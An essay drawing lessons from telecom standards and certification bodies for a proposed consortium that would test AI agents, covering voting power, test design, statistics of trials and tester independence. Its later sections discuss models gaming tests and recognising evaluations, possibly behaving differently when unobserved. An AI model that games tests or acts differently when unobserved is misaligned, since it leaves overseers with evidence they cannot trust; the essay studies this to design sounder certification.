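A large company can gain votes by joining through several subsidiaries. Suppose one of the eight manufacturers enrols five subsidiaries and so controls six of 23 votes. The proposal backed by ten operators and three other manufacturers now has only 57% of the vote and fails under the 71% rule. The company now needs one more vote to block a proposal, instead of five.

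The dual majority does not solve this problem. The manufacturers' side now has 13 votes, and the company can block any proposal with one ally. With two more subsidiaries, it would have eight of 15 votes and could decide the manufacturers' position alone. The operators could still reject any rule they did not want, but the other manufacturers could no longer affect their side's position.

At 3GPP, companies can also build up votes with few people. Deutsche Telekom complained in 2021 that voting rights accumulate when delegates change the organisation they represent between meetings. Under the current rules, one delegate could represent three subsidiaries in rotation. If all the meetings were face to face, each subsidiary would miss only two in a row and would keep its vote. The delegate could then cast one vote directly and the other two by proxy.

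In early 2024, 3GPP capped the number of votes from one corporate group at 16 in any ballot, with no more than eight through the same regional body. The limits are built into the voting software, according to 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*. But a group with 16 votes can still block a proposal alone when members cast 55 votes or fewer. GCF's articles do not cap the number of affiliated members, though each full member can have only one director at a time.

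Ownership would be harder to deal with in AI than in telecoms. 3GPP defines a corporate group as companies whose accounts are consolidated in one set of financial statements, which leaves out minority stakes. Microsoft would therefore count as unrelated to OpenAI, and Amazon as unrelated to Anthropic, so Microsoft and Amazon could vote as independent deployers. An AI consortium would need a wider definition that included large shareholdings and probably also revenue from reselling a developer's models or supplying its computing power. Google would have to be classed as a developer, no matter how many models it bought from other companies.

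### Influence before anyone votes

Formal technical votes are rare at 3GPP. Its public list shows 13 scheduled between May 2019 and November 2023, two of which were cancelled, alongside dozens of elections for chairs and vice chairs. The threat of a vote may affect many more decisions, but participants gain most of their influence by writing proposals, running meetings and finding allies.

Six suppliers (Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE) made 54% of the written contributions to 3GPP from 2016 to October 2023 (PYMNTS, 2024). These companies are about 1% of the members, and none is a network operator. No other company made more than 3% of the contributions. A contribution may be trivial or rejected, so these figures measure effort better than success. Still, members who don't submit a draft usually have to debate one that another member wrote.

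Suppliers also held many of the chair and vice chair positions. In October 2021, Samsung had seven, Huawei had six, and Ericsson, Qualcomm and China Mobile had four each, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. China Mobile was the only operator among these five. Since 2025, 3GPP has limited how many positions in a working group members from any one region can hold. It has no similar rule to balance buyers and suppliers.

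This kind of concentration also occurs outside telecom. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) examines the World Wide Web Consortium, where 20 of 397 member organisations supplied half the representatives in groups open only to members. Participation was more even in groups that anyone could join, with a Gini index (0 for complete equality, 1 for complete concentration) of 0.44, compared with 0.68 in the members' groups. The two kinds of group do different work, so open membership may not explain the difference.

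Companies also prepare their positions outside the standards body. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing through cooperation*, tracked the same firms over time to study how they influenced 3GPP. Firms that took part in outside technical consortia contributed more to new 3GPP specifications. Those that had become central in the technical committees then had more success with change requests, which are proposals to amend a specification already under way. Alliances with other 3GPP members may also have helped. Firms with more at stake may both join more consortia and write more proposals, so these links may not be causal. Even so, the results suggest that developers would still have influence if they lost their votes. They could agree a common position at the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry body, before a deployer consortium met to discuss the question.

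Researchers can study all this because 3GPP keeps unusually full records. In *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, Baron and Gupta (2018) built a database of membership, attendance, chairs, work items, contributions and votes, and concluded that standards development depends heavily on voluntary contributions from members. An earlier version, *Unpacking 3GPP Standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015), appeared when Gupta and one of the other two authors were at Qualcomm. Qualcomm is among the six largest contributors, so it has an interest in how people see the process, but other researchers can check the underlying documents. If an AI consortium published the same kinds of records, outsiders could see who had proposed a weaker test and who had supported it.

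Conflicts between members can also delay standards. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards and works by rough consensus. Its work slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. Simcoe compared its proposed standards with documents it published for information only. More commercial participation was associated with longer delays for the standards but not for the informational documents. This suggests that disputes over who would gain from a standard caused the delays, since greater technical complexity should have slowed both kinds of document.

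The lesson for AI could be to publish test methods quickly, for information only, and to decide separately which results a model needs for a certificate. Members could then start using a new test while still arguing about the pass mark. If they had to settle both together, developers might replace the models before the test was ready.

### Two lawsuits about committees

TruePosition, an American company, sold equipment that located mobile phones, including those of people calling the emergency services, by timing when their signals reached the network's antennas. In 2011, it sued Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent, claiming they had conspired to keep this method out of 3GPP's fourth-generation standard and put their own in. It alleged that the companies' employees had used their positions as chairs to delay its proposal and speed up their own. It also sued 3GPP and ETSI for letting this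 happen.

A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the first complaint because it contained too few facts to suggest a conspiracy, but let an amended version go ahead in 2012. The case ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. In July 2014, 3GPP added competition law duties to its procedures. It now trains chairs in competition law and has them remind every meeting that the leadership must be impartial. The timing suggests a connection with the lawsuit but does not prove one. Chairs still work for member companies, and candidates need a letter of support from the company they represent.

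The facts are much clearer in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), which concerned a safety code. The society (ASME) publishes a boiler code that most American states had made law. Boilers need a device that cuts off the fuel if the water level falls too low, because a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel sold a competing version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

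A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice chair of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chair and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chair, who had helped draft it. He wrote an answer suggesting that such a device might be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the answer, on ASME's letterhead, to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

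The Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law. ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, but the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. The Court reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse and that liability would encourage it to do so.

In the Hydrolevel affair, two people harmed Hydrolevel by controlling one interpretation of the ASME code, without having to win a vote or change the text. AI tests will need a great deal of interpretation. Someone has to decide, for example, whether an agent that deletes a file after an ambiguous instruction has failed. If an employee of a rival developer decides, the consortium could harm an innocent company and have to pay damages. A consortium could publish each question with the name of whoever asked it, and invite the affected developer to respond before anyone rules on it. These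 steps would have made the ASME scheme much harder to carry out.

### What developers should help decide

Developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out. They can tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, and whether test questions appeared in the training data. They can also find mistakes in a test. Early GSM testing had such mistakes, according to Colin Hamling, an engineer who worked for British operators and later for GCF. When a phone and a network simulator disagreed, engineers could not at first tell which one had implemented the specification incorrectly. A consortium that excluded developers would make more of these errors, and some good models would fail as a result.

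Another argument is that companies are more willing to accept tests they helped to write. GCF's record gives this some support. Only Nokia and Motorola certified phones in 2000, but by August 2013 the scheme covered 60 of the 69 models on sale online at Carphone Warehouse, a large British retailer, according to Nielsen. Five of the other nine were iPhones, which Apple did not certify even though it was a GCF member. GCF says Apple did the testing anyway and gave the results to each operator separately. A supplier whose phones operators badly wanted could therefore belong to GCF without certifying them, and leading AI developers might do the same with a similar body.

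The savings from avoiding repeated tests might have persuaded manufacturers to join with fewer votes, so the high coverage also does not show that they needed half the voting power.

The main argument against giving developers votes is that they could block the tests they expected to fail. They may more often weaken tests through compromise, because that attracts less attention. GCF's members could safely compromise on how much notice manufacturers should get of new tests, which they set at 110 days, but a safety threshold should depend on the harm it is meant to limit. Suppose deployers want an agent to leak confidential data in no more than one of 10,000 attempts, and developers propose one in 100. A compromise of one in 1,000 would be based on the two proposals rather than on the harm leaks cause. Developers would also know their own models' results in advance, so they could argue for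 a pass mark just below them.

Excluding developers would not remove all pressure for easy tests, because deployers also want to use the newest models and a failed test makes that harder. But the pressure is likely to be weaker, since a deployer can often buy another model faster than a developer can replace its own.

A consortium could sensibly work with developers on technical questions, such as whether a test measures what it is meant to, whether the equipment works, how testers can access a model securely and how much notice a developer needs. Developers could comment on every draft, and the consortium could publish their comments with its replies. A developer that thought a result was wrong could ask an independent reviewer to check it for factual errors. The consortium would have to negotiate access, because it cannot force a developer to open its systems. But it could set a minimum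 level of access without the developer's consent and list any model that did not meet it as untested.

Deployers should keep control of the list of risks, the pass mark, the rulings on unclear cases, the choice of testers and the publication of results. They should also decide when to suspend a certificate and who may join the consortium. Developers could attend some of these discussions but should leave before the vote. The chair should work for the consortium, because an employee of a member company would also have that company's interests to serve.

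GCF's annual budget and membership fees also need approval from a majority of the operators and a majority of the manufacturers, so either group could hold up funding for the whole scheme. Developers with the same power over an AI consortium could refuse to fund tests they disliked, even without a veto over individual tests.

The deployers would then need a voting rule among themselves. A single high threshold has a serious weakness, because it favors whichever outcome takes effect when a vote fails. If a safety test lapses each year unless 71% of members renew it, slightly more than 29% can end it, but if the test stays in force until 71% vote to remove it, the same minority can keep it. Members could address this by letting a simple majority add a test or raise a pass mark, and requiring a larger majority to remove a test or lower the mark.

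## Turning a requirement into a test

Once a consortium has chosen which risks to cover, someone has to write down exactly what a product must do and how a laboratory will check it. For GSM phones, this was written in the conformance specification, GSM 11.10. The July 2000 draft has more than 1,800 pages (ETSI, 2000). One of its tests checks whether a phone calls only the numbers on a permitted list. In much the same way, deployers want AI agents to stay within the permissions their users give them.

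### A phone that calls only listed numbers

Fixed dialling lets a parent or an employer limit a phone's outgoing calls to a list of numbers. The list is stored on the SIM card, the chip that identifies a subscriber, and locked with a separate PIN. The SIM only holds the list, and the phone has to refuse calls to other numbers, so a careless phone manufacturer could make the list useless.

The requirement comes from the core specifications, mainly GSM 11.11, which covers the connection between phone and SIM. ETSI divides the requirement into six parts for testing. The phone must start up correctly with the list active. It must allow a call to a listed number, and to a listed number with extra digits at the end. It must refuse a listed number with digits missing from the end, and any number not on the list. It must always allow an emergency call.

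The rule on extra digits probably lets callers reach an extension behind a company switchboard, though it could look like a loophole. Either way, the tester doesn't have to decide how to treat extra digits, because the specification covers them.

The test's stated purpose is to verify each of the six parts. Where the law made a test compulsory, ETSI also had to justify it. ETSI's *Digital cellular telecommunications system (Phase 2); Attachment requirements for mobile stations* (1998) justifies a related test for phones that lack fixed dialling. If someone put a restricted SIM into such a phone and the phone ignored the list, the subscriber could end up paying for calls to unauthorised numbers.

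To set up the test, the tester connects the phone to a system simulator, which records what the phone sends. The simulator broadcasts a fixed location code, 246/81/0001, and places no restrictions on access. The SIM has an active list, and its ordinary phone book is blocked.

The tester switches on the phone, enters the PIN and tries five calls: a listed number, a second listed number followed by 123, a third listed number without its last digit, the unlisted number 1234567, and an emergency call. To pass, the phone must send the first two calls and the emergency call over the air, and must block the other two. Without the calls that must succeed, a phone with a broken transmitter would pass, since it never calls an unlisted number.

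Other tests have a numerical limit. 3GPP's *26.2 Initial tests* gives a phone 0.7 seconds to begin responding when the network calls it, and requires it to spread its first requests evenly over the available time slots. These requirements exist because a phone that gets this procedure wrong could block other phones or overload the network.

### When the phone and the simulator disagree

A simulator can be wrong too. In the early 1990s, Cellnet and Vodafone developed one for testing the first GSM phones, with help from test houses and equipment makers. Colin Hamling, who worked on it, told the Global Certification Forum that disputed results were hard to settle because engineers had no reference implementation. That would have been a phone or network that everyone accepted as correct, which they could have compared with the phone under test and the simulator.

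Suppose a phone blocks a listed number with extra digits, and the simulator reports a failure. The fault could be in the phone's software or the simulator's, the written test could misstate the requirement, or the core specification could be ambiguous. Under ETSI (2000), if the test and a core specification differ, the core specification prevails. An ambiguous core specification has to go back to the committee that wrote it.

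To validate a test case, engineers run it on real equipment and trace each unexpected result to one of these causes. This gets easier as more products become available. If one phone fails and five from other makers pass, the fault is likely in the phone. If all six fail on one simulator but pass on another, the simulator is the more likely cause. If all six fail on every simulator, the test or the specification is probably wrong. Early GSM engineers had too few phones and simulators to make many of these comparisons, and authorities relied on interim tests.

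The problem returned when the Global Certification Forum (GCF) certified its first phone, the Nokia 6210, in 2000. Claus Andre Madsen, then at Nokia, remembers "a lot of work on the fly" in the first round of validation, because both the phones and the test equipment behaved unexpectedly. For third-generation (3G) phones, GCF set up a technical group that collected the validation reports along with the requirements.

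Tests kept changing after they came into use. ETSI's *Digital cellular telecommunications system (Phase 2); Mobile Station (MS) conformance specification* (2001) lists 15 published editions between March 1996 and August 2000, or about one every four months. Some later changes corrected plain mistakes. 3GPP's *CR 11.10-4 R99* (2004), a request for changes to a related test specification, concerns a test in which the user enters nothing. The test accepted only one way of coding the phone's empty reply, so a phone that used another valid coding could have failed. In another request, 3GPP members proposed correcting "incorrect codings, test purpose descriptions and acceptance criteria".

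The fixed dialling test changed little because engineers had already defined the requirement well. 3GPP's *27.18 Fixed Dialling Number (FDN)*, from the specification that replaced GSM 11.10, keeps the same five calls. The emergency call must use 911 on phones for one American frequency band, and devices that can't carry speech are exempt from that call.

### What counts as a requirement

This makes the dispute between operators and manufacturers look more reasonable. Operators wanted more tests, while manufacturers accepted only those tied to a written requirement. A manufacturer cannot design a phone to meet an unwritten rule, and if the phone then fails, there is no text to settle whether the phone or the test is at fault.

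But operators also had a good argument, because a poor phone, such as one with a weak battery, could meet every written requirement. ETSI limited GSM 11.10 to the minimum needed to ensure adequate performance and prevent interference, and noted that it might not include everything a user needs.

The Global Certification Forum partly addressed this concern by treating performance separately from conformance. In 2011, it added performance items for acoustics, battery life and antennas, which members considered relevant but did not require for certification. Operators could then compare phones on these points without first agreeing on a pass mark.

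An AI consortium could do the same with the many properties that nobody has specified yet. For example, it could measure how often agents misreport what they have done and publish the figures without passing or failing anyone. Members would learn what a good result looks like, which would help them set a limit later. But a developer can ignore a measurement more easily than a failed test.

GSM 11.10 also lists its own gaps. For phones with GPRS, an early mobile data service, ETSI stated that "several important tests are missing" and named the types of phone and the features affected. An AI certificate should include a similar list, because buyers will otherwise assume that a general word such as "safe" covers whatever worries them.

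### The same test for an AI agent

Suppose a consortium requires that an agent does not act outside its permissions. A law firm wants to give an agent access to one client's folder and let it send email to that client. A test modelled on fixed dialling might look like this:

| Part of the test | Phone | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Call only listed numbers | Use only listed folders and email addresses |
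| Starting conditions | Simulated network, SIM with an active list | Simulated office with invented files, written list of permissions |
| Actions that must succeed | Call a listed number, with or without extra digits | Summarise a file in the client's folder or one of its subfolders |
| Actions that must not happen | Call a listed number with a digit missing, or an unlisted number | Open the folder above the client's, or email a stranger |
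| Always allowed | Emergency call | Stop and ask a person |
| Pass limit | Every result correct | Not agreed |

The comparison works quite well for simple cases, and a deployer could run this test today. It gets harder when the agent has to interpret its instructions. One of the client's files, which the agent is allowed to read, might contain a password to the firm's accounting system, and nobody has told the agent whether it may use the password. Or a partner might tell the agent to do whatever is needed to finish by noon. Two sensible lawyers could disagree about whether the agent broke the rule, whereas a phone either sends a number over the air or doesn't. The consortium would need to settle dozens of such cases in writing, and it would discover many of them only by running the test.

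The consortium would also have to decide what product it is testing. In a well-run office, ordinary access software would stop the agent from opening other clients' files, whatever the model tried to do. If the agent tries and the software blocks it, the complete system has passed but the model has arguably failed. Guidance on testing whole systems from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, summarised in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), recommends realistic test environments and measures that cover both the outcome and how the system reached it. For permissions, testers could report attempts and completed breaches separately. A deployer with strong access controls would care mostly about completed breaches, while other deployers could use the result for attempts to see how much they were relying on those controls.

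AI evaluation also lacks a reference model whose behaviour is accepted as correct, and another AI model often does the scoring, so a consortium would face Hamling's problem again whenever the agent and the scorer disagreed. But testers can make partial references. They could write one simple program that follows the permission list mechanically and ten others that each break it in a known way. A valid test should pass the first program and fail the other ten, as well as a program that does nothing.

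This last check is worth doing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that one existing test of agents counted empty responses as successes. They concluded that such faults could make estimates of an agent's performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

The third thing missing is a closed set of conditions. For some phone tests, ETSI allows the tester to choose one "arbitrary" value from a set, although the phone has to comply for every value in it. This is reasonable if the phone's software applies the same rule to every value, as it normally does when it checks a number against a list. One unlisted number can then stand in for millions of others. Testers can't assume the same of an AI model. It might refuse to open a file when a user asks directly, but open it when the request comes in another language, after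 50 other tasks or inside a forwarded email. Each of these conditions needs its own trials, and nobody can list them all.

### Do AI tests measure what their names suggest?

A phone test for fixed dialling involves dialling numbers, so it fairly obviously measures the right thing. Many AI tests measure something more abstract through a convenient substitute. For example, a test might use multiple-choice questions about ethics to measure safe behaviour. Researchers call the match between a test and the property it is meant to measure construct validity.

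For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined the property being measured, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. A consortium therefore can't simply collect popular tests and attach pass marks to them. But the benchmarks came from research conferences and were mostly not intended for certification, so the review doesn't show that a consortium's own tests would be as weak.

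Government institutes were still agreeing on the basics in 2026. Their first joint guidance, which AISI describes, starts with how to define an evaluation's objective and choose a suitable benchmark. It then covers how to make results comparable, since changing a model's settings or the scoring rules can alter the outcome. France's institute for AI evaluation adds that testers with limited resources should first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it.

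A deployer consortium has to decide whether its members should buy a model, and it can use that decision to reject weak tests. If members would buy the model regardless of a test's result, the test does not belong in the certificate.

### Setting a limit and counting the trials

The pass limit for an agent should depend on the harm that failures cause. A deployer could start from the loss it is willing to bear:

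Acceptable failure rate = acceptable yearly loss / (tasks per year × average loss per failure)

A bank whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a year might accept $1 million in annual losses from breaches that cost $50,000 each on average. It could therefore tolerate 20 breaches a year, or two per million tasks. In this invented example, which counts only the bank's own losses, a limit such as "99% safe" would be far too weak because it would allow 100,000 breaches a year.

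Showing that an agent meets a low limit on failures takes many trials. If an agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So if an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of that result.

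| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 |

Showing that the bank's limit of two failures per million is met would take 1.5 million trials without a failure. Three million such trials are enough to show a rate of at most one in a million, but a widely used model could still fail 1,000 times a day at that rate. That might be acceptable if each failure only misfiled a letter, but it would be catastrophic if each one gave someone working instructions for a weapon.

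If testers see one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials in total, instead of three million, to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Developers also need a margin, because an agent that fails at exactly that rate has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would need a true failure rate of about one in 58 million.

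One practical advantage of testing AI agents over phones is that testers can run many copies of an agent at once. If each trial took ten minutes, three million trials would take 57 years in sequence, but 10,000 copies could finish them in about two days. At a dollar per trial, the total cost would be $3 million. A consortium of large companies could afford that for one requirement, though probably not for hundreds of requirements every time a developer released a new version.

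### Why 3,000 trials may count as 30

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but trials written by one team usually aren't. The team might write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times with small changes to the names and dates. An agent that handles a scenario correctly once will probably handle most of its variations correctly too, so these 3,000 trials provide less information than 3,000 independent ones would.

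Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials:

Effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials per scenario, and r measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 3,000 trials in groups of 100 and an r of 0.5, the effective number of trials is about 59. A test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above roughly 5%, instead of 0.1%. If the results within each scenario were identical, the 3,000 trials would count as only 30, and the limit would be about 10%. The adjustment is approximate, particularly when there are no failures from which to estimate r, but it shows that a large number of trials can be misleading.

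A second error is harder to correct, because the team can test only situations it has thought of. Suppose 1% of real tasks involve something missing from the test, such as a scanned document with handwritten instructions, and the agent exceeds its permissions in one of every 100 such tasks. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, and three million more trials on the situations already in the test would not reveal these failures.

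Deployers are well placed to reduce this error because they have records of the tasks that their employees and customers give to AI systems. They could remove personal details from those records and draw trials from them at random. The sample would represent current members' use much better than tasks that one team made up, but it would be less reliable for new kinds of work or for companies unlike the members.

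No sampling method measures resistance to attackers well. Attackers look for an input that makes the agent fail and then use it repeatedly, so the average failure rate on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how well an agent will resist them. A tester has to search for weaknesses as an attacker would and report how much time and skill the search took. This is useful to a deployer, but it can't be converted into a failure rate.

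### Products that do better in tests than in use

The fixed dialling test would have been easy to cheat. GSM 11.10 gave the unlisted number that testers would dial, so a manufacturer could have programmed its phones to block only 1234567. Probably few manufacturers were tempted, because checking a number against a list takes only a few lines of software, so meeting the requirement was the simplest way to pass.

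Where tests were less clear, developers adapted their products to them in unhelpful ways. In the early years of 3G, testing companies implemented the same test cases in different programming languages and interpreted them differently. Bjarke Nielsen, then Qualcomm's director of technical standards, told the Global Certification Forum that "quirks and workarounds became the norm" in device development, and that nobody could be certain how devices would perform in the field.

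An AI developer can often pass a test much more easily than it can meet the requirement behind it. Training a model on examples that resemble the test may improve its score without making it respect permissions elsewhere. This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to cheat, because published test questions and discussions of them spread online and end up in training data.

A more serious problem is that a product may be able to detect when it is being tested. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. A GSM manufacturer could have done something similar by programming its phones to look for the simulator's published location code. Both deceptions require engineers to write them into the product, which leaves evidence that investigators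 could find.

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Invented companies, unusually tidy files and an obvious temptation may all reveal that a scenario is a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report it published with that model in 2025, describes trials in which the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. This weakens the evidence from any test the model passes, though it does not prove that the model would behave worse in use.

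If a model recognises every trial as a test, three million trials without a failure show only how it behaves when it believes someone is testing it. Its failure rate in ordinary use could be the same or a thousand times higher, and the statistics cannot correct for any difference. Testers can make their environments more realistic, for instance by building them from members' real tasks. They can also compare runs in which the model seems to recognise the test with those in which it doesn't. Neither method is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without showing it.

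Evaluation awareness probably does little damage to tests for ordinary faults, such as an agent misunderstanding which folder it may use, because the model would make the same mistake whether or not it knew it was being tested. It matters most for deliberate misbehaviour, where the model can do what its user wants but has learned to act differently when unobserved. A consortium should therefore be much more cautious about certifying the absence of deliberate misbehaviour than the absence of ordinary faults.

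### Secret tests and published ones

Phone testers could publish almost everything, so manufacturers ran the tests themselves before applying for approval and fixed many faults that way. They also found mistakes in the tests, which is partly why GSM 11.10 improved so often. Publication would also help a consortium of buyers legally, because a developer that fails an open test will find it harder to argue, as Radiant Burners did, that its customers used no objective standard.

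Secret tests are harder to train for, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the scoring is correct, so an error like the one in the 2004 change request could survive for years. Secrecy may also end after the first use. When testers reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer can record every question. It could promise not to look, but the consortium would need some way to verify that.

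ETSI's rule on arbitrary values suggests a compromise. The phone's manufacturer knows the requirement, the procedure and the full set of values, but not which value the tester will pick. Similarly, an AI consortium could publish the requirement, the rulings on unclear cases, the scoring method and many worked examples, but write new trials for each round. It could release the trials after use, except those that would help someone cause serious harm.

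The consortium could also mix published trials with new ones in each round and compare the failure rates. If an agent fails one in 10,000 of the published trials but one in 100 of equally difficult new ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the test, whether deliberately or not. The consortium should then base its decision on the new trials. This check can detect an agent that has memorised the published trials, but not one that recognises tests in general, since the new trials may look just as artificial as the old ones.

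A developer whose model fails should be able to see the trials the model failed, and will want to, because some of the failures will be the tester's mistake. Once the developer has seen a trial, it can no longer be used as a secret test. A consortium that wants both fair appeals and fresh tests therefore has to keep paying people to write new trials, and should budget for this every year from the start.

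## Choosing, checking and paying the testers

A consortium that keeps paying for new trials also needs testers who will run them well and report the results honestly. It has to decide who picks the testers, who pays them, who checks their work and who can read their reports. In many industries, the company that makes the product picks and pays the tester, because it wants the certificate. A strict tester then risks losing its next contract to a lenient one.

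### Manufacturers that test their own phones

In the Global Certification Forum (GCF) scheme, the manufacturer declares that its phone complies. The forum's *GCF Certification* (2018) lists the steps. An Assessment Capable Entity, an organisation that knows the rules well, draws up a test plan. A Recognised Test Organisation (RTO) runs the tests, and the Assessment Capable Entity checks that the phone has passed them all. The manufacturer's certification manager then uploads a declaration and downloads the certificate. None of these steps requires GCF staff to examine the phone.

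GCF first set up the RTO scheme to help manufacturers find laboratories with the right experience, according to GSMA's *7layers qualifies as GCF Recognised Test Organisation*. Using an RTO became compulsory on 1 January 2013, according to Wikipedia's *Global Certification Forum*. But the Global Certification Forum's *Test Facilities & Test Solution Vendors* says an RTO can belong to an operator or a manufacturer, so a manufacturer with its own RTO can test its own phones.

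To become an RTO, an organisation declares that it understands the Global Certification Forum's procedures and can carry out the tests. It also needs outside accreditation. *Testing (RTO)*, published by the Forum, requires ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, for laboratories that run conformance tests and for commercial laboratories that run field trials. A manufacturer's in-house field trial team has the most to gain from a pass, but it can meet a looser requirement, ISO 9001, which is a general quality management standard and isn't specific to testing.

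This arrangement works fairly well for phones because operators can catch a false declaration. When a manufacturer certifies a phone, GCF notifies all its operator members, who can download the detailed result of every test. They can also repeat a test, and a manufacturer that cheated would damage its standing with the companies that sell its phones. A deployer of an AI model could similarly catch a false claim about how well an agent handles invoices, but not one about how the model behaves when nothing in its input suggests it is being monitored.

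Even honest laboratories can get different results. Kevin Spalding, who founded a field testing company, told the Global Certification Forum that testing methods differed once other organisations began offering the tests. GCF hired an independent consultant to assess the variation around the world, and because of the findings it created a full-time quality manager post in 2019, six years after RTOs became compulsory. GCF's history does not give the size of the differences, and Spalding's company competed with some of the laboratories he was describing. Still, GCF is unlikely to have created a permanent post for a trivial problem. Results are likely to vary more in AI testing, because two teams trying to break a model's safeguards may use quite different methods and differ in skill.

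### Auditing the maker as well as the product

Testing base stations and other network equipment for security faults is closer to AI safety evaluation than testing phones for dropped calls, because security faults can stay hidden for years. The GSM Association's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) combines an audit of how a manufacturer develops and maintains its products with laboratory tests of those products. 3GPP writes the security requirements and test cases that the laboratories use.

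Under GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2022), the manufacturer first assessed its own processes and signed a claim that they met the requirements. Auditors then read its documents and visited its development sites. A single unmet requirement meant failing the whole audit. If the manufacturer passed, it could send a product to a laboratory, which ran 3GPP's tests and looked for evidence that the manufacturer had followed the audited processes when building that product. Without this last check, a manufacturer could show the auditors one way of working and use another.

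An AI consortium has good reason to copy the two-part design, because no set of trials can cover everything a model might do. For example, auditors could examine how a developer decides that a model is ready for release and whether it has ever overruled its own safety staff. They could then ask for the records of the model being tested to check whether the developer followed its stated procedure.

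The rules on independence are a weaker model. The GSM Association (GSMA) appointed two auditing firms by open tender, and the manufacturer chose one and contracted with it directly. The manufacturer also chose and contracted the laboratory, which any kind of company could own. GSMA names the auditors as atsec and NCC Group. According to atsec's *Telecommunication Industry*, atsec is also an authorised product evaluator, so it can sell both the audits and the product evaluations. With only two auditors, each knew which rival would get the work if a customer left.

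Manufacturers also had a lot of control over the results. The auditors and the manufacturer had to agree on the report and both sign it. The GSM Association received a copy but did not review or interpret it. The manufacturer decided which operators could read the full report. A manufacturer that passed could publish a summary, so the public could see who had passed but not who had failed or how often a manufacturer had tried. Any party could take a dispute to a three-person committee that could revoke a product's evaluation or a laboratory's accreditation, but an operator that had not seen a report would have found it hard to challenge.

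The GSM Association (GSMA) has since changed part of this. Its *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (NESAS, 2025) requires auditors and laboratories to be authorised by a "scheme owner", which can be any organisation or public authority that adopts the specifications. An authority with no commercial stake could therefore run a stricter version. GSMA also says that NESAS does not certify manufacturers or their products. Operators get evidence and decide whether the equipment is secure enough.

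Commsrisk, a trade website, also pointed out that Huawei, one of the manufacturers that went through the audit, was a major sponsor of the GSM Association, which had just cut a fifth of its staff after its main trade show was cancelled. Because the association appointed the auditors, this gave outsiders a reason to doubt them, though it is not evidence that they were lenient. Better rules could have removed that reason. An AI consortium that took sponsorship from developers would have the same problem.

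### A test centre that Huawei paid for

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in 2010 in Banbury, England, to examine the Huawei equipment in British networks. Huawei owned it indirectly, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). Huawei also funded the centre and employed its staff, who needed British security clearance. The 1991 Terminal Directive would have barred such a body from approving telephones.

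In 2013, a parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement. The government left the staff on Huawei's payroll, partly to preserve their access to the company's source code. In 2014 it set up an Oversight Board. A senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other officials and representatives of the British operators sat on it too.

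In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board told the government's National Security Adviser that the centre had provided assurance that any risks from Huawei's equipment were sufficiently mitigated. Two years later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the board could give "only limited assurance". One reason was that the centre could not reliably turn the source code it had inspected into the exact software running in British networks, so its engineers might have been studying a different program from the one the operators used.

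The next report, published in March 2019, was harsher. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) quotes its finding of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. The board did not attribute these defects to interference by the Chinese state. One product contained 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four versions, so engineers would have struggled to fix a flaw in every copy. In 2020 the board still saw limited progress, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*.

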